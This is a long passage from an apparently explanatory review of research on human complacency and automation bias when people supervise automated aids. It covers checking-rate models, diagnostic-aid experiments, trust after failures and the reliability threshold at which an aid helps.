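If a system fails once in 50 hours (*r* = 0.02), with *L* = 400 and *c* = 1, the best rate is 2 checks an hour, at a total cost of 4 an hour. If the system becomes ten times more reliable, the best rate falls to about 0.63 checks an hour, or one every 95 minutes. The rate falls only by a factor of about three because it is proportional to the square root of *r*.

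A supervisor who checks once an hour is checking too rarely for the less reliable system, and this raises the hourly cost from 4 to 5. For the more reliable system, the same supervisor is checking more often than needed, which raises the cost from about 1.26 to 1.40. The same habit is complacent with the first system and sceptical with the second, so nobody could tell which it was by watching the supervisor alone.

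A person who checks at the best rate can still miss failures. Someone checking twice an hour would miss an unusual failure that lasted no more than ten minutes two times in three, and someone checking every 95 minutes would miss it about nine times in ten. The error Ruth missed could be of this kind.

In this calculation, over-trust is an underestimate of *r*. A supervisor who thought the less reliable system failed once in 500 hours would check 0.63 times an hour instead of 2, and the expected cost would rise from 4 to almost 7. But if Ines estimates *r* correctly and a check costs her 10 because her other patients need her, her best rate is also 0.63, without any over-trust. Their records of checks would look the same, even though only the over-trusting supervisor would be making a mistake.

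Real supervisors seldom know *r*, *L* or *c*, and a check doesn't always reveal a fault. Different assumptions can also change the answer considerably. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* models a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automatic. The model assigns a penalty to how people divide their attention between the tasks, and the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was.

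The model's developers applied it to data from an earlier experiment and found that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, which the paper concludes is inconsistent with complacency being the reason for their poor performance.

### Counting the checks

Dietrich Manzey and colleagues met Moray's demand by recording what people checked. Their participants supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system, which automatically kept oxygen, pressure and other conditions within range. When a fault occurred, an automated aid sounded an alarm and offered a diagnosis, and the participant sent a repair order. Each reading that could confirm or contradict the diagnosis was hidden until the participant clicked on it, and then it appeared for ten seconds, so the computer logged every check.

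In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) explain that the group set the standard by analysing the task to find which readings were needed to verify each diagnosis beyond doubt. Verifying the simplest faults took two readings, and moderately complex ones took three or four. The most complex took two readings and two control actions, because the readings alone fitted two different faults. A participant's score was the share of these steps completed between the alarm and the repair order.

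Bahner, Hüper and Manzey introduced the method in 2008 in an experiment with 24 people. Some received wrong diagnoses from the aid during training, while the others were only told that it might fail. Both groups checked less than full verification required, but those who had experienced failures came closer. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, 21 per cent of participants followed it. Most who made this commission error hadn't verified the diagnosis properly.

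The companion experiment by Bahner and colleagues used a different kind of failure in training. In one group, the aid gave no alarm for two of the ten practice faults, while the other group again received only a warning. The 23 engineering students then worked through 14 faults. The aid missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

Students who had experienced missed alarms checked the system more often when nothing seemed wrong than students who had only been warned, opening about 19 readings a minute compared with 14. At the first missed alarm that followed, 18 per cent of them made an omission error, compared with 80 per cent of the students who had only been warned. After that failure, the difference between the groups almost disappeared.

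But the training did not change how the students treated diagnoses. Both groups opened on average 60 per cent of the readings relevant to a diagnosis, and 74 per cent of all the students followed the wrong one at the end. The students who had seen the alarm fail watched for missed alarms, but still accepted diagnoses as readily as everyone else. This is hard to explain if complacency is a single level of trust in the aid, and fits better with Lee and See's functional specificity.

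The experiment also linked less checking to later error. Over the first nine faults, when the aid was always right, students who later detected its wrong diagnosis opened 89 per cent of the relevant readings, while those who later followed it opened 49 per cent. The researchers measured this difference before anyone had made a mistake, so they didn't have to infer poor checking from the mistake itself. However, only about six students detected the wrong diagnosis, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

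### Looking without seeing

About a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading that contradicted it. Manzey and colleagues found many more such cases in the first of their two experiments. They divided 56 engineering students into four groups of 14. One group diagnosed faults by hand, and the other three had aids that did increasing amounts of the work, from diagnosis alone to carrying out the repair. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed it. Of the 14 without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

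Incomplete checking could explain only seven of the 18 errors, because the other 11 students had opened all the readings they needed. Overall, the students who followed the wrong diagnosis did not complete significantly fewer of the necessary steps than those who rejected it.

While the aid was right, the students who would later detect its error and those who would miss it spent about the same time on each reading. When it was wrong, the students who detected the error slowed down sharply, while the others kept to their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues suggested that the students who missed the error were still going through the checks but no longer attending to what they saw. The timing fits that explanation but doesn't establish it, since a student might slow down because she has already noticed that the reading contradicts the aid.

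A second experiment tested the idea more directly with 88 students, all using the most automated aid. As soon as a student had accepted or rejected the aid's wrong diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked which readings the student had checked and what those readings showed. Of the 11 students who accepted the diagnosis, six had skipped some checks. The other five had completed them all, but four of these could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was much lower. Only one of the 11 knew about all the contradictory evidence and followed the aid anyway, and he couldn't give a clear reason.

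By contrast, of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling the readings. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey explain in *Misuse of automation* (2010), an earlier account of the same experiment, that only students who passed a 45-minute test of manual fault-finding could take part, so ignorance of the system is an unlikely explanation for the errors. Misremembering is harder to rule out, because a student who read the low flow correctly and then accepted a diagnosis that implied normal flow might recall a normal reading a minute later. The best evidence for looking without seeing is also limited because it comes from only four people.

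The effect still matters for the definition of complacency. A standard that counts opened readings would class 11 of the 18 students in the first experiment as careful supervisors, although they relied on the aid for an answer already available in the evidence in front of them. To detect this, a researcher would have to measure what people take in, which a log of clicks doesn't record.

### Checking that outlasts distrust

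In the second experiment, Manzey and colleagues also asked students to rate their trust in the aid, which allows a more direct test of whether complacency is excess trust. They compared two groups who worked with the aid for two hours. One group saw a wrong diagnosis at the start, while the other saw only correct ones until the end.

The early failure sharply reduced trust, which then recovered slowly as the aid proved right again. Checking did not decline as trust returned, although it should have if complacency were simply excess trust. Students who had experienced the failure carried out on average 97 per cent of the necessary checks, with no significant change across the two hours. In the other group, trust rose for most of the session, but checking stayed at about 92 per cent.

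The result is weaker evidence against the over-trust view than it first appears. The group that experienced the early failure never trusted the aid as much as the other group did, and it checked more, as one would expect if trust affected checking. Scores were also so close to 100 per cent that a change would have been hard to detect. But a researcher who had only the trust ratings would have predicted a decline in checking, and checking did not decline.

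Across all 88 students, seeing the aid fail early also greatly reduced errors at the end. Only 2 of the 44 who had already seen the aid fail followed its last wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who hadn't. Whether a student had seen 5 or 20 correct diagnoses beforehand made no significant difference.

### Whether full verification is the right standard

The Berlin researchers borrowed the word "eutactic" for their list of the checks a person must make to be certain of a diagnosis. Moray and Inagaki instead wanted to know how much checking is best when attention is scarce, and the best amount may leave some uncertainty.

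By a rough calculation, full verification may not have been worthwhile in the simulation. Students with the most automated aid took about 21 seconds from the alarm to the correct repair order. If checking took up most of that time, verifying 19 diagnoses to catch one mistake would have taken five or six minutes. Following the wrong diagnosis wasted a one-minute repair and meant finding the real fault by hand, which probably took two or three minutes in all. The students also had two other tasks to attend to, and a counter showed them how long the fault had lasted.

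Despite their commission errors, the students with an aid identified faults correctly more often overall than those without one. Excluding the fault that the aid got wrong, they identified almost all faults correctly, compared with about 91 per cent in the group without an aid.

Two points support the opposite view. Time is a poor measure of what is at stake when the oxygen supply fails, and if *L* is large enough, everything is worth checking. The researchers had also told the students to check each diagnosis before sending a repair order. This gave the experiment a standard that didn't depend on estimating whether a check was worthwhile. By that standard, the students who skipped checks were complacent, though they may not have been by Moray's test.

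The choice of standard also affected whether complacency seemed to grow. Manzey and colleagues counted both the readings that were relevant to a diagnosis and the smaller set that was strictly necessary. In the first experiment, students opened fewer of the relevant readings as the session went on, so they became more complacent by that count, but they kept completing about 93 per cent of the necessary checks. Manzey and colleagues regarded the change as an improvement, since the students had learned to skip checks they didn't need.

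The effort of checking seems to have affected the necessary checks too. Students completed 98 per cent of them for the simplest faults and 91 per cent for the most complex. The shortfall on complex faults was greatest with the aid that also carried out repairs. Students who used it generally opened the readings but left out the control actions, which took the most time. A higher *c* should make anyone check less, whether or not they trust the aid too much. But the most complex diagnoses were the ones that readings alone couldn't settle, so skipping the control actions was risky.

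A standard for checking is therefore workable only if researchers state its purpose. Full verification suits a test of whether people follow an instruction to check. A researcher judging whether people use their attention well needs to know how much time and effort a check takes, how much harm an error would do, and what failure rate people could reasonably have expected, since the students could not have known that the aid would fail exactly once.

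### The "folk model" dispute

The safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel thought a better standard would not be enough. In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), they used complacency as their main example of a folk model, an everyday explanation that researchers have adopted as if it were science. Like the critics SKYbrary cites, they objected that such models only replace one label with another. They also argued that no evidence could prove the models false, and that people readily extend them to situations they were never meant to cover. They wanted researchers to focus less on inferred states of mind and more on characteristics of performance.

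In *The danger of losing situation awareness* (2015), Dekker repeated the charge of circularity in a form he took from the psychologist John Flach. He argued that people explain lost situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on around them) by complacency, and infer the complacency from the lost awareness. He was criticizing the model that Parasuraman and Manzey proposed in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), which treats complacency as a matter of how people allocate attention when other tasks compete with the automated one.

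Dekker was especially worried about how such terms are used outside the laboratory. NTSB investigators cited both complacency and lost situation awareness to explain why an airline crew took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, in an accident that killed 49 people. In a criminal case, prosecutors argued that an operator had "lost situation awareness" and was therefore negligent in causing two deaths. Dekker objected that the loss is only "the difference between what you knew then versus what I know now", which hindsight can always produce.

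The label "complacency" can also be too broad to explain much. Aerossurance reports that "complacency and over familiarity" was a factor in 75 per cent of the accidents and incidents involving track workers that Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch examined, going back to 2005. In a near miss at Bessacarr, near Doncaster, in 2015, a team had walked back without trouble along a line that was open to trains, and assumed they could do the same after lunch. All of them agreed that complacency had played a part, but their assumption and the reason for it explain more about the near miss.

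Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant, has proposed that investigators describe such cases in terms of risk. One worker may fail to notice a danger, while another notices it and decides to accept it. This distinction answers at least one of Dekker and Hollnagel's complaints, because it breaks the label into parts that call for different remedies.

In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to Dekker and Hollnagel, defending situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation as scientific concepts supported by many experiments. They argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, physiology and people's own ratings, and can distinguish them from performance. They also rejected the claim that the concepts could not be proved false. They did not set out to defend complacency, the main example in Dekker and Hollnagel's attack. Their defence of trust covers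 complacency only if complacency is a form of trust, which the example of the two nurses gives reason to doubt.

*Broken components versus broken systems*, a later reply to Dekker, argues that he had tacitly adopted one approach to situation awareness, and that anyone who started there would end up questioning the whole concept. It argues, in the words of its title, that "it is systems not people that lose situation awareness". On this view, the Royal Majesty's officers, displays and alarms together lost track of the ship's position. This avoids blaming one officer for what the equipment failed to show him, but it doesn't establish whether he should have checked the Loran-C more often.

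The Berlin experiments answer Flach on complacency better than either reply does, although the researchers didn't design them to. His charge of circularity depends on complacency being inferred from the failure it is supposed to explain. Bahner and colleagues instead measured checking during nine faults on which nothing went wrong, and then found that it predicted who would make the error. Evidence can count against the concept, because this claim could have failed the test, and a version of it did fail when Manzey and colleagues found that necessary checks didn't distinguish the students who made the error from those who avoided it.

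Dekker also goes too far when he says Moray and Inagaki showed that complacency is "nonsense". They show that a missed failure does not by itself prove complacency, and they describe a comparison that would. But Dekker's criticism holds for most accident reports, because investigators rarely have the records needed for that comparison. For example, nobody on the Royal Majesty had logged how often the officers looked at the Loran-C.

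## How a tendency becomes complacent behaviour

A log of someone's checks can show that they monitored a system too little, but not why. Dietrich Manzey and Elin Bahner proposed an explanation in 2005, which Bahner developed in 2008. It starts from complacency potential, a person's tendency to monitor automation too little. *(Over)Trusting AI Recommendations* (2024), a paper on AI route advice, describes a chain in their framework that runs from this tendency to the behaviour, and then from the behaviour's consequences to what the person does later. The person, the automation and the situation all have an influence.

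Parasuraman and Manzey extended the framework in 2010 to cover automation bias as well as complacency. On their account, a nurse who accepts a dose without checking it resembles a pilot who doesn't watch the autopilot, because both fail to attend to information they should be using. Their version is a box-and-arrow diagram without equations.

### From potential to error

Suppose Ruth, the nurse who tends to trust machines, has used the dosing aid for some weeks. Her complacency potential depends on three things: the system, including how reliable and predictable it is; Ruth herself, including her attitude to technology and how prone she is to boredom and everyday mental slips; and her experience with the aid. She likes machines, the aid seldom errs and nothing has gone wrong so far, so her potential is high. It could still be low with a bedside monitor that often gives false alarms, because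 her general readiness to trust machines is only one influence on it.

Whether Ruth neglects the patient's chart on a given shift depends on her complacency potential, the task context (such as how many other jobs need her attention) and her momentary state (such as how tired she is). Even with a high potential, she may check every dose on a quiet night, but on a hectic one that potential becomes an attentional bias, and she gives the chart less attention than the task requires.

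A person may look at the right information and still show the bias. Some students in the Berlin experiments opened the right readings without taking them in. Manzey and colleagues also cite a study in which pilots in a simulator looked at their flight management system's mode indicator and still made errors about the mode.

The attentional bias then weakens Ruth's awareness of the situation. She knows the recommended rate but doesn't know that the latest blood results make it too high. This leads to a commission error only if the aid recommends a wrong rate, and to an omission error only if it fails to warn her of a problem.

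If the diagram is right, a hospital could reduce errors without changing anyone's potential for complacency, for example by giving the nurses fewer competing tasks. Every nurse on a ward could also be complacent without any errors occurring, as long as the aid kept working.

### What the model leaves out

The model covers failures of attention, so it excludes users who lack the knowledge to check. A new nurse who has never learned to calculate a heparin rate might read the chart carefully and still accept a wrong recommendation. She needs training rather than a reminder to pay attention.

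The model also leaves out people who notice that the evidence contradicts the system and deliberately follow the system anyway. Researchers usually count this as automation bias, so Manzey and colleagues write that the model explains "at least most kinds" of it. This may be rare, since only one student in their second experiment clearly did it.

Inattention and ignorance may become harder to tell apart over time, because people who leave a task to a machine get less practice at it. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students controlled the life-support system by hand before and after a period with an aid. Those whose aid had carried out the repairs did not get better at stabilising the system, while the other groups did. Their ability to diagnose faults did not suffer, perhaps because most of them kept checking the aid's diagnoses. A user who stopped checking for a year might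 lose that ability too, and the model has no link for this loss of skill.

The model covers Ines, who distrusts the aid but has no time to check it, because a heavy workload can draw attention away from the chart even when complacency potential is low. But the diagram doesn't show how much attention would have been enough, so readers can't tell from it whether she was complacent.

### The two feedback loops

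What happens after each use changes the potential for the next one. Reichenbach and colleagues explain the two ways in which this can happen.

When a system gives good advice, the user trusts it more and eventually puts less effort into checking it. If skipping a check has no bad consequences, the saved effort acts as a reward, and the user skips more checks. Researchers call this self-reinforcing process "learned carelessness". It is strongest with reliable systems, because skipping a check on them seldom has bad consequences.

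The opposite loop begins when the user notices a failure. Trust falls, the user checks more, and complacency potential drops. Reichenbach and colleagues expected one noticed failure to have a much stronger effect than one success.

Some invented numbers can show how the loops interact. Let potential, *p*, run from 0 to 1, and suppose that each uneventful session closes a tenth of the gap between *p* and 1. If Ruth starts at 0.30, her potential after *n* uneventful sessions is

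*p*(*n*) = 1 − 0.7 × 0.9^*n*,

which reaches about 0.76 after ten. Suppose also that a noticed failure halves potential, while an unnoticed one has the same effect as an uneventful session. Ines follows the same rules but starts at 0.10.

| Invented complacency potential | Ruth | Ines |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| After ten uneventful sessions | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| After a failure in the next session, if she notices it | 0.38 | 0.34 |
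| After the same failure, if she misses it | 0.78 | 0.72 |

After noticing a failure, Ruth would need nine more uneventful sessions to return to 0.76, so one failure temporarily undoes the effect of many successes.

The difference between the nurses shrinks from 0.20 to 0.07 in ten sessions, after which it matters less than which nurse notices the failure. If only Ruth notices it, she ends up far less complacent than Ines, although she was more trusting at the start. A questionnaire completed then would have ranked them in the wrong order. The difference shrinks because both nurses are assumed to drift towards the same maximum. If Ines's potential could never rise above 0.40, the questionnaire would remain informative for longer.

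Noticing a failure depends on checking. If the chance of noticing one is 1 − *p*, Ruth would have a 70 per cent chance at the start and only a 24 per cent chance after ten quiet sessions. As she becomes more complacent, she is therefore less likely to have the experience that could correct her complacency.

Giving each nurse a single number for complacency potential is also too simple, because a noticed failure may reduce that potential for one function of a system and leave it unchanged for another. When Bahner and colleagues let students experience missed alarms, the students watched more closely for missed alarms but kept accepting wrong diagnoses.

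### How trust and checking recover after a failure

The best-established part of the loops is that trust falls after a failure and recovers slowly. In Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment with a simulated pasteurisation plant, even a single failure could reduce operators' trust considerably.

Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, adapted Lee and Moray's equations for the US Air Force to predict how much work a pilot would hand over to automation. They explain that Lee and Moray needed only present conditions and those one step earlier to predict trust, and that adding older events did not improve the fit. Similarly, under the invented rule for Ruth, her next value depends only on her current one and on what has just happened.

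Raeth and Reising nevertheless gave their pilots a longer memory, using a weighted average of several past moments, and added the mission's danger as an influence. They based these changes on their understanding of earlier research, not on new data from pilots in combat.

Manzey and colleagues found a similar asymmetry between failures and successes. Students rated their trust in the diagnostic aid on a ten-point scale before each half-hour block and at the end of the session. It took about 20 correct diagnoses to offset one early wrong diagnosis. A second failure at the end of the session reduced trust again, but by less than the first. Under the halving rule, two failures at similar levels of trust would cause similar drops, so people may remember more from a failure than their current level of trust can represent. Once they know the aid sometimes fails, they may find the next failure less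 surprising.

Checking did not decline as trust recovered, so the researchers concluded that a failure affects behaviour for longer than it affects stated trust.

A recent driving experiment found nearly the reverse. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) put 40 people in a simulator of a self-driving car on a motorway. Participants could watch YouTube on a tablet but remained responsible for safety. On their third drive, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds, near the beginning for half of them and near the end for the others. The researchers asked for trust ratings eight times during each drive and used eye-tracking glasses to record how much participants watched the road.

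Among drivers who experienced the early failure, trust fell immediately, then recovered fully over several ratings. Monitoring rose when the car swerved but soon fell again, returning to normal before trust did. By the end of the drive, monitoring did not differ significantly from its level at the start.

The kind of failure may explain the difference. A driver can see when a swerve starts and ends, so there is an obvious moment to stop watching so closely. A student can discover a wrong diagnosis only by checking, so finding one is a reason to check all the later ones. The instructions also differed, as the Berlin researchers told students to verify every diagnosis, while the drivers were allowed to watch videos. No experiment has yet compared the two kinds of failure directly, but the contrast suggests that the speed of the loops varies between systems.

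### Whether first failures do more harm to trust

Researchers also disagree about whether early or late failures reduce trust more. Two experiments outside driving reached opposite conclusions. One measured trust with a questionnaire after the session and found that late failures reduced it more. The other added up changes in trust during the session and found that early failures reduced it more.

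Ebinger and colleagues think the methods produced both results. People who answer a questionnaire just after a late failure give it too much weight because they still remember it vividly. Adding up ratings gives a late failure too little weight, because the session ends before the low ratings that follow can accumulate.

They avoided both problems by comparing each driver's last rating before the failure with the first one after it. They expected early failures to reduce trust more, reasoning that experienced users understand a system better and can make more sense of its mistakes. Trust fell by 31 per cent after an early failure and by 35 per cent after a late one, but the difference was not statistically significant. With about 20 drivers in each group, the results are compatible with a late failure reducing trust by up to about 19 percentage points more than an early one, or by about 12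 points less. The timing may matter, but the experiment gives little reason to think that trust is especially fragile early on.

All the drivers had also completed two earlier drives, one of them with small swerves. The researchers told them that each drive used a different version of the system, but even an "early" failure on the third drive came after about half an hour of automated driving.

### Failures that people do not notice

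A failure should reduce complacency only if the user notices it. The best evidence for this comes from *Near-Perfect Automation* (Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues, 2021), in which 73 people monitored three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made only two mistakes, one miss and one false alarm. Only 34 per cent of participants identified the miss, while 67 per cent identified the false alarm, probably in part because only the false alarm gave them something to check.

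Trust fell among people who detected the failures and rose among those who did not. The two loops predict this split. In Ruth's case, her potential falls to 0.38 if she notices a failure and rises to 0.78 if she misses it. The people whose trust rose drew a sensible conclusion from the evidence they had, since as far as they knew, the system had performed perfectly for 40 minutes. Their trust became less accurate because they had missed the failures.

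The eye-tracking data suggest that attention was involved. People who detected the false alarm moved their eyes in a more complex pattern in the two minutes around it, and those who detected the failures looked longer at the centre feed and returned to it more often. However, the two minutes included time after the false alarm, so some people may have looked around more because they had already noticed something wrong.

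The experiment also does not establish the whole loop. The researchers did not control who noticed the failures, so those who did may have differed in other ways that affected their trust. Also, a rise in trust is not the same as a rise in complacency potential or a fall in later checking.

Sato, Chancey and Yamani (2025), in *Automation to Autonomy*, followed trust and attention over a longer period. In three sessions, 75 people performed a tracking task while monitoring a system using signals that were 70 per cent reliable. Their trust in the system's performance increased, while they looked less and less at the monitoring task. Their trust based on how the system worked, or on what it was for, did not increase.

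Sato and colleagues suggest that trust rose because participants were calibrating it to what the system could do. Someone who at first expected the system to be right half the time would have good reason to trust it more. Learned carelessness would also produce rising trust and declining attention, but it develops through uneventful use. This system was wrong three times in ten, and participants who noticed its errors should have become more careful. Participants might also have looked less because of practice or boredom, since trust could rise and looking decline without one causing the other.

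### Which links have support

In the verification experiments, several students who followed a wrong diagnosis had skipped checks or could not report what they had seen, which supports the model's account of how neglect leads to error. Its account of what leads to neglect is less certain.

An experiment by Sarter and Schroeder, which Manzey and colleagues describe, illustrates the influence of the system. Pilots dealt with ice on the wings or tail of an aircraft. One aid identified where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do. Both aids improved pilots' decisions when the aids were right. When they were wrong, pilots made worse decisions than they did with no aid, and the aid that recommended actions did more harm. This suggests that people rely less critically on automation that does more of the work.

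Other results don't fit that pattern. In an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, people with the most automated aid spent more time checking its diagnoses, although that aid gave them a fixed interval in which to veto its plan. Manzey and colleagues found no difference in commission errors between three aids that did increasing amounts of the work. Because these experiments measured checking or errors, they can't test the path shown in the diagram, in which the system affects behaviour through complacency potential.

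The effect of context is also hard to isolate. Ebinger and colleagues compared a drive in sunshine with one in heavy rain, in which participants also believed that half their payment depended on how well they drove. On the riskier drive, they spent 27 per cent of the time looking at the video instead of 42 per cent, and took manual control about three times instead of once. But the car also swerved slightly on that drive, so the system's behaviour changed along with the situation. Average trust fell from 5.7 to 3.8 out of 7. The context may have changed attention directly, or the swerves may have made people trust the car less.

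Manzey and colleagues report that almost all the students who had never seen the aid fail skipped some checks, but only a minority followed the wrong diagnosis. They take this as a sign that some people are more prone to automation bias than others. It could also reflect chance, since a student who skips one check in ten may happen to skip the one that would have revealed the error.

The largest gap is that the experiments on the loops measured trust ratings, eye movements or checks instead of complacency potential. They therefore don't show that a noticed failure lowers this potential or that a month without one raises it. *(Over)Trusting AI Recommendations* concludes that researchers have not investigated the framework sufficiently.

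### Whether evidence could refute the model

A diagram with two opposing loops can fit almost any result unless it includes an estimate of how strong each loop is. If people check less after a quiet period, learned carelessness can explain it. If they check more, a failure they noticed can explain it. If nothing changes, the two effects may have cancelled out.

Learned carelessness on its own makes a falsifiable prediction. Among people who have never seen a system fail, those who have seen it succeed more often should make more errors when it first fails. When Manzey and colleagues tested this, 6 of 22 students followed a wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones, but only 3 of 22 did after 20. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it is in the opposite direction to the prediction. The researchers called the lack of an effect "somewhat contrary to expectations", yet concluded that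 their results as a whole supported the 2010 model.

They could reply that carelessness takes months or years to develop and that their sessions lasted at most two hours. This is a reasonable defence, and they mention the short timescale as a limitation. But the slow effect of long and uneventful use, which is the part of the model most relevant to a ship's officer or a nurse, therefore still lacks a good test.

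Models with equations are easier to prove wrong than models without them. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) presents a computer simulation of how people perform with automation. The simulation reproduces the decline in monitoring, the effects of variable reliability and task complexity, and the benefit of periodically handing control back to the operator. Reproducing known findings is easier than predicting new ones, but the wrong pattern would still have shown that the model had failed. Lee and Moray's equations could likewise have fitted their operators' behaviour poorly.

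Researchers could test the 2010 model in a similar way by controlling who learns about a failure. They could expose everyone to the same mistake, reveal it to a randomly chosen half, and then measure complacency potential, attention and later errors in both groups. The model predicts that potential will fall only among people who know about the mistake, and that they will make fewer errors because they are more attentive. If they made fewer errors without being more attentive, that would cast doubt on the model's central claim that complacency works through attention.

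## What workload and reliability do to monitoring

Experimenters can't easily change how much people tend to trust machines, but they can change how many tasks people have and how often the automation fails. If such changes alone can make monitoring worse, people can behave complacently without being prone to complacency. The best-known test of this is Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), which the NTSB cited and Moray and Inagaki criticised.

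### Three tasks at once

An earlier report by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describes the main experiment in detail. Twenty-four adults worked on a simple flight simulation with three tasks on one screen. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred, and switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level. Automation handled the third task, watching four gauges for malfunctions.

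Sixteen times in each ten-minute block, a gauge's pointer moved away from the middle of its scale. Usually the automation detected this, turned on a red light and corrected the fault in four seconds. When the automation failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key before the fault disappeared by itself.

For some participants, the automation's reliability was constant, and it detected either 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block (87.5 per cent) or 9 of them (56.25 per cent). For the others, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Everyone completed four half-hour sessions, and the automation stopped working altogether for the last 20 minutes.

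People using automation with constant reliability caught 33 per cent of its failures, while those using automation with variable reliability caught 82 per cent. The gap was clear after about 20 minutes. When the automation stopped working, the constant-reliability group improved but did not catch up. In a second experiment, participants had only the gauges to watch, and they caught nearly all the failures whether reliability was constant or variable.

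The researchers had predicted the effect of constancy from the psychologist Ellen Langer's argument that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and that this view hardens if the device keeps behaving the same way. Automation that changes every ten minutes gives them less chance to form such a view.

The level of reliability made less difference than the researchers had expected. People with the 56 per cent automation had seven failures to catch in each block instead of two, but their results did not differ significantly from those of people with the 87.5 per cent automation. This is weak evidence that the level doesn't matter, because the comparison probably involved only about six people on each side. Still, the result makes over-trust a less obvious explanation, since automation that misses seven of 16 malfunctions gives people little reason to trust it. But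 participants may not have known how bad it was, because when they missed a failure, the light stayed green and the fault soon vanished, leaving no sign that anything had gone wrong.

The instructions may also have lowered the 33 per cent figure. The researchers told participants to focus on the tracking and fuel tasks because the gauges would be automatic, but also to supervise the automation and respond to anything it missed. Someone who seldom looked at the gauges was following the first half of that instruction. Everyone received the same instructions, so they can't explain the gap between the groups, but they make the 33 per cent a doubtful measure of how complacent people are in general.

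Automation with variable reliability leaves people with more failures to catch, although it looks like a remedy for poor monitoring. The table combines the two detection rates, assuming that the 33 per cent detection rate applies equally to both levels of constant reliability.

| Automation | Malfunctions it detects | Share of the rest that people catch | Malfunctions nobody catches |
|---|---|---|---|
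| Constant, high | 87.5% | 33% | About 8% |
| Constant, low | 56.25% | 33% | About 29% |
| Variable | 72% on average | 82% | About 5% |

By this estimate, the variable automation and its users missed slightly fewer malfunctions than the reliable automation and its users, although the variable automation itself was much worse. The researchers likewise found that person and machine together did better with variable reliability, especially after the total failure. The extra vigilance did not measurably harm other tasks, as tracking and fuel management were about equally good in all groups. Even so, few designers would make a good system worse to gain three percentage points, and the gain would disappear if the system were much more reliable to begin with.

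Another experiment in the 1992 report shows the effect of workload. A different 24 people did the same three tasks by hand, then with one task automated. They responded faster to the gauges when the tracking or the fuel management was automated, although this benefit faded with practice. They also had to watch for small irregularities in the automated task. They reported half of those in the tracking and a quarter of those in the fuel management, which was the most complex task.

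People do not always monitor well even when monitoring is their only task, but then no other task competes for their attention. In the 1980s, researchers for the Federal Aviation Administration asked people to watch simulated air traffic with and without a computer aid that occasionally failed to detect a conflict. They expected the aid to make people less alert and worse at detecting conflicts, but found that it did not.

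### When the automation fails only once

The automation in the 1993 study failed at least 12 times an hour. In 1996, Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman used a more realistic rate of one failure in a 30-minute session. One group did all three flight tasks, a second monitored only the engine gauges, and a third did a simple visual vigilance task.

The people with three tasks were worse at detecting the failure than at detecting a malfunction when they controlled everything by hand. They were also more likely to catch the failure in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. People who monitored only the gauges did equally well early and late.

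But performance also fell over time in the simple vigilance task, where nothing competed for attention, so workload can't be the whole explanation. People become worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch for them, and this decline may add to the effect of a high workload. A nurse could miss an alarming reading because she is busy with something else, or because she has spent an hour watching a single monitor.

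Bailey and Scerbo (2007) also tested people on a single failure, over three sessions of flying a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays. Monitoring was worse when the system was more reliable, and it declined as people gained experience with the system. In the 1993 experiment, by contrast, the level of reliability made no significant difference. That experiment compared a poor system with a mediocre one, and both failed every few minutes. Bailey and Scerbo included levels closer to those of real equipment, at which a person may see no failure for a whole session.

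A third pattern appears when one person supervises several systems that differ in reliability. Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, gave 96 people three automated displays that were 70, 85 and 95 per cent reliable. The participants detected failures about equally well on all three displays, and eye tracking showed that they divided their attention roughly equally among them. They missed more failures when their workload was high. They also failed to detect the automation's misses about two and a half times as often as its false alarms.

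Foroughi and colleagues conclude that people who monitor several displays trust them as a single system by default. The participants' equal attention to the displays fits that explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, in which they scanned the screen by habit and never worked out which display was least reliable. Either way, they did not give that display the extra attention it needed.

In a 1997 review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley list several influences on monitoring, including workload, the level and consistency of the automation's reliability, and how noticeable its state is. The later experiments fit that list, but they don't show that monitoring falls by a fixed amount with each rise in reliability. The size of the effect seems to depend on whether people can notice the failures and whether they experience one system or several.

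### The 70 per cent threshold

Even if an unreliable aid keeps people alert, it may be so bad that they would do better without it. In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon combined earlier experiments to find the point at which this happens. People with an aid tended to do better than people working alone if its reliability was above about 70 per cent, and worse if it was below.

The number is less certain than its frequent repetition suggests. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) repeated the analysis more rigorously for the Federal Aviation Administration, using 12 studies. It estimated the threshold at 65 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 39 to 72 per cent. If the true threshold is near the bottom of that range, an aid that is wrong six times in ten could still be worth having.

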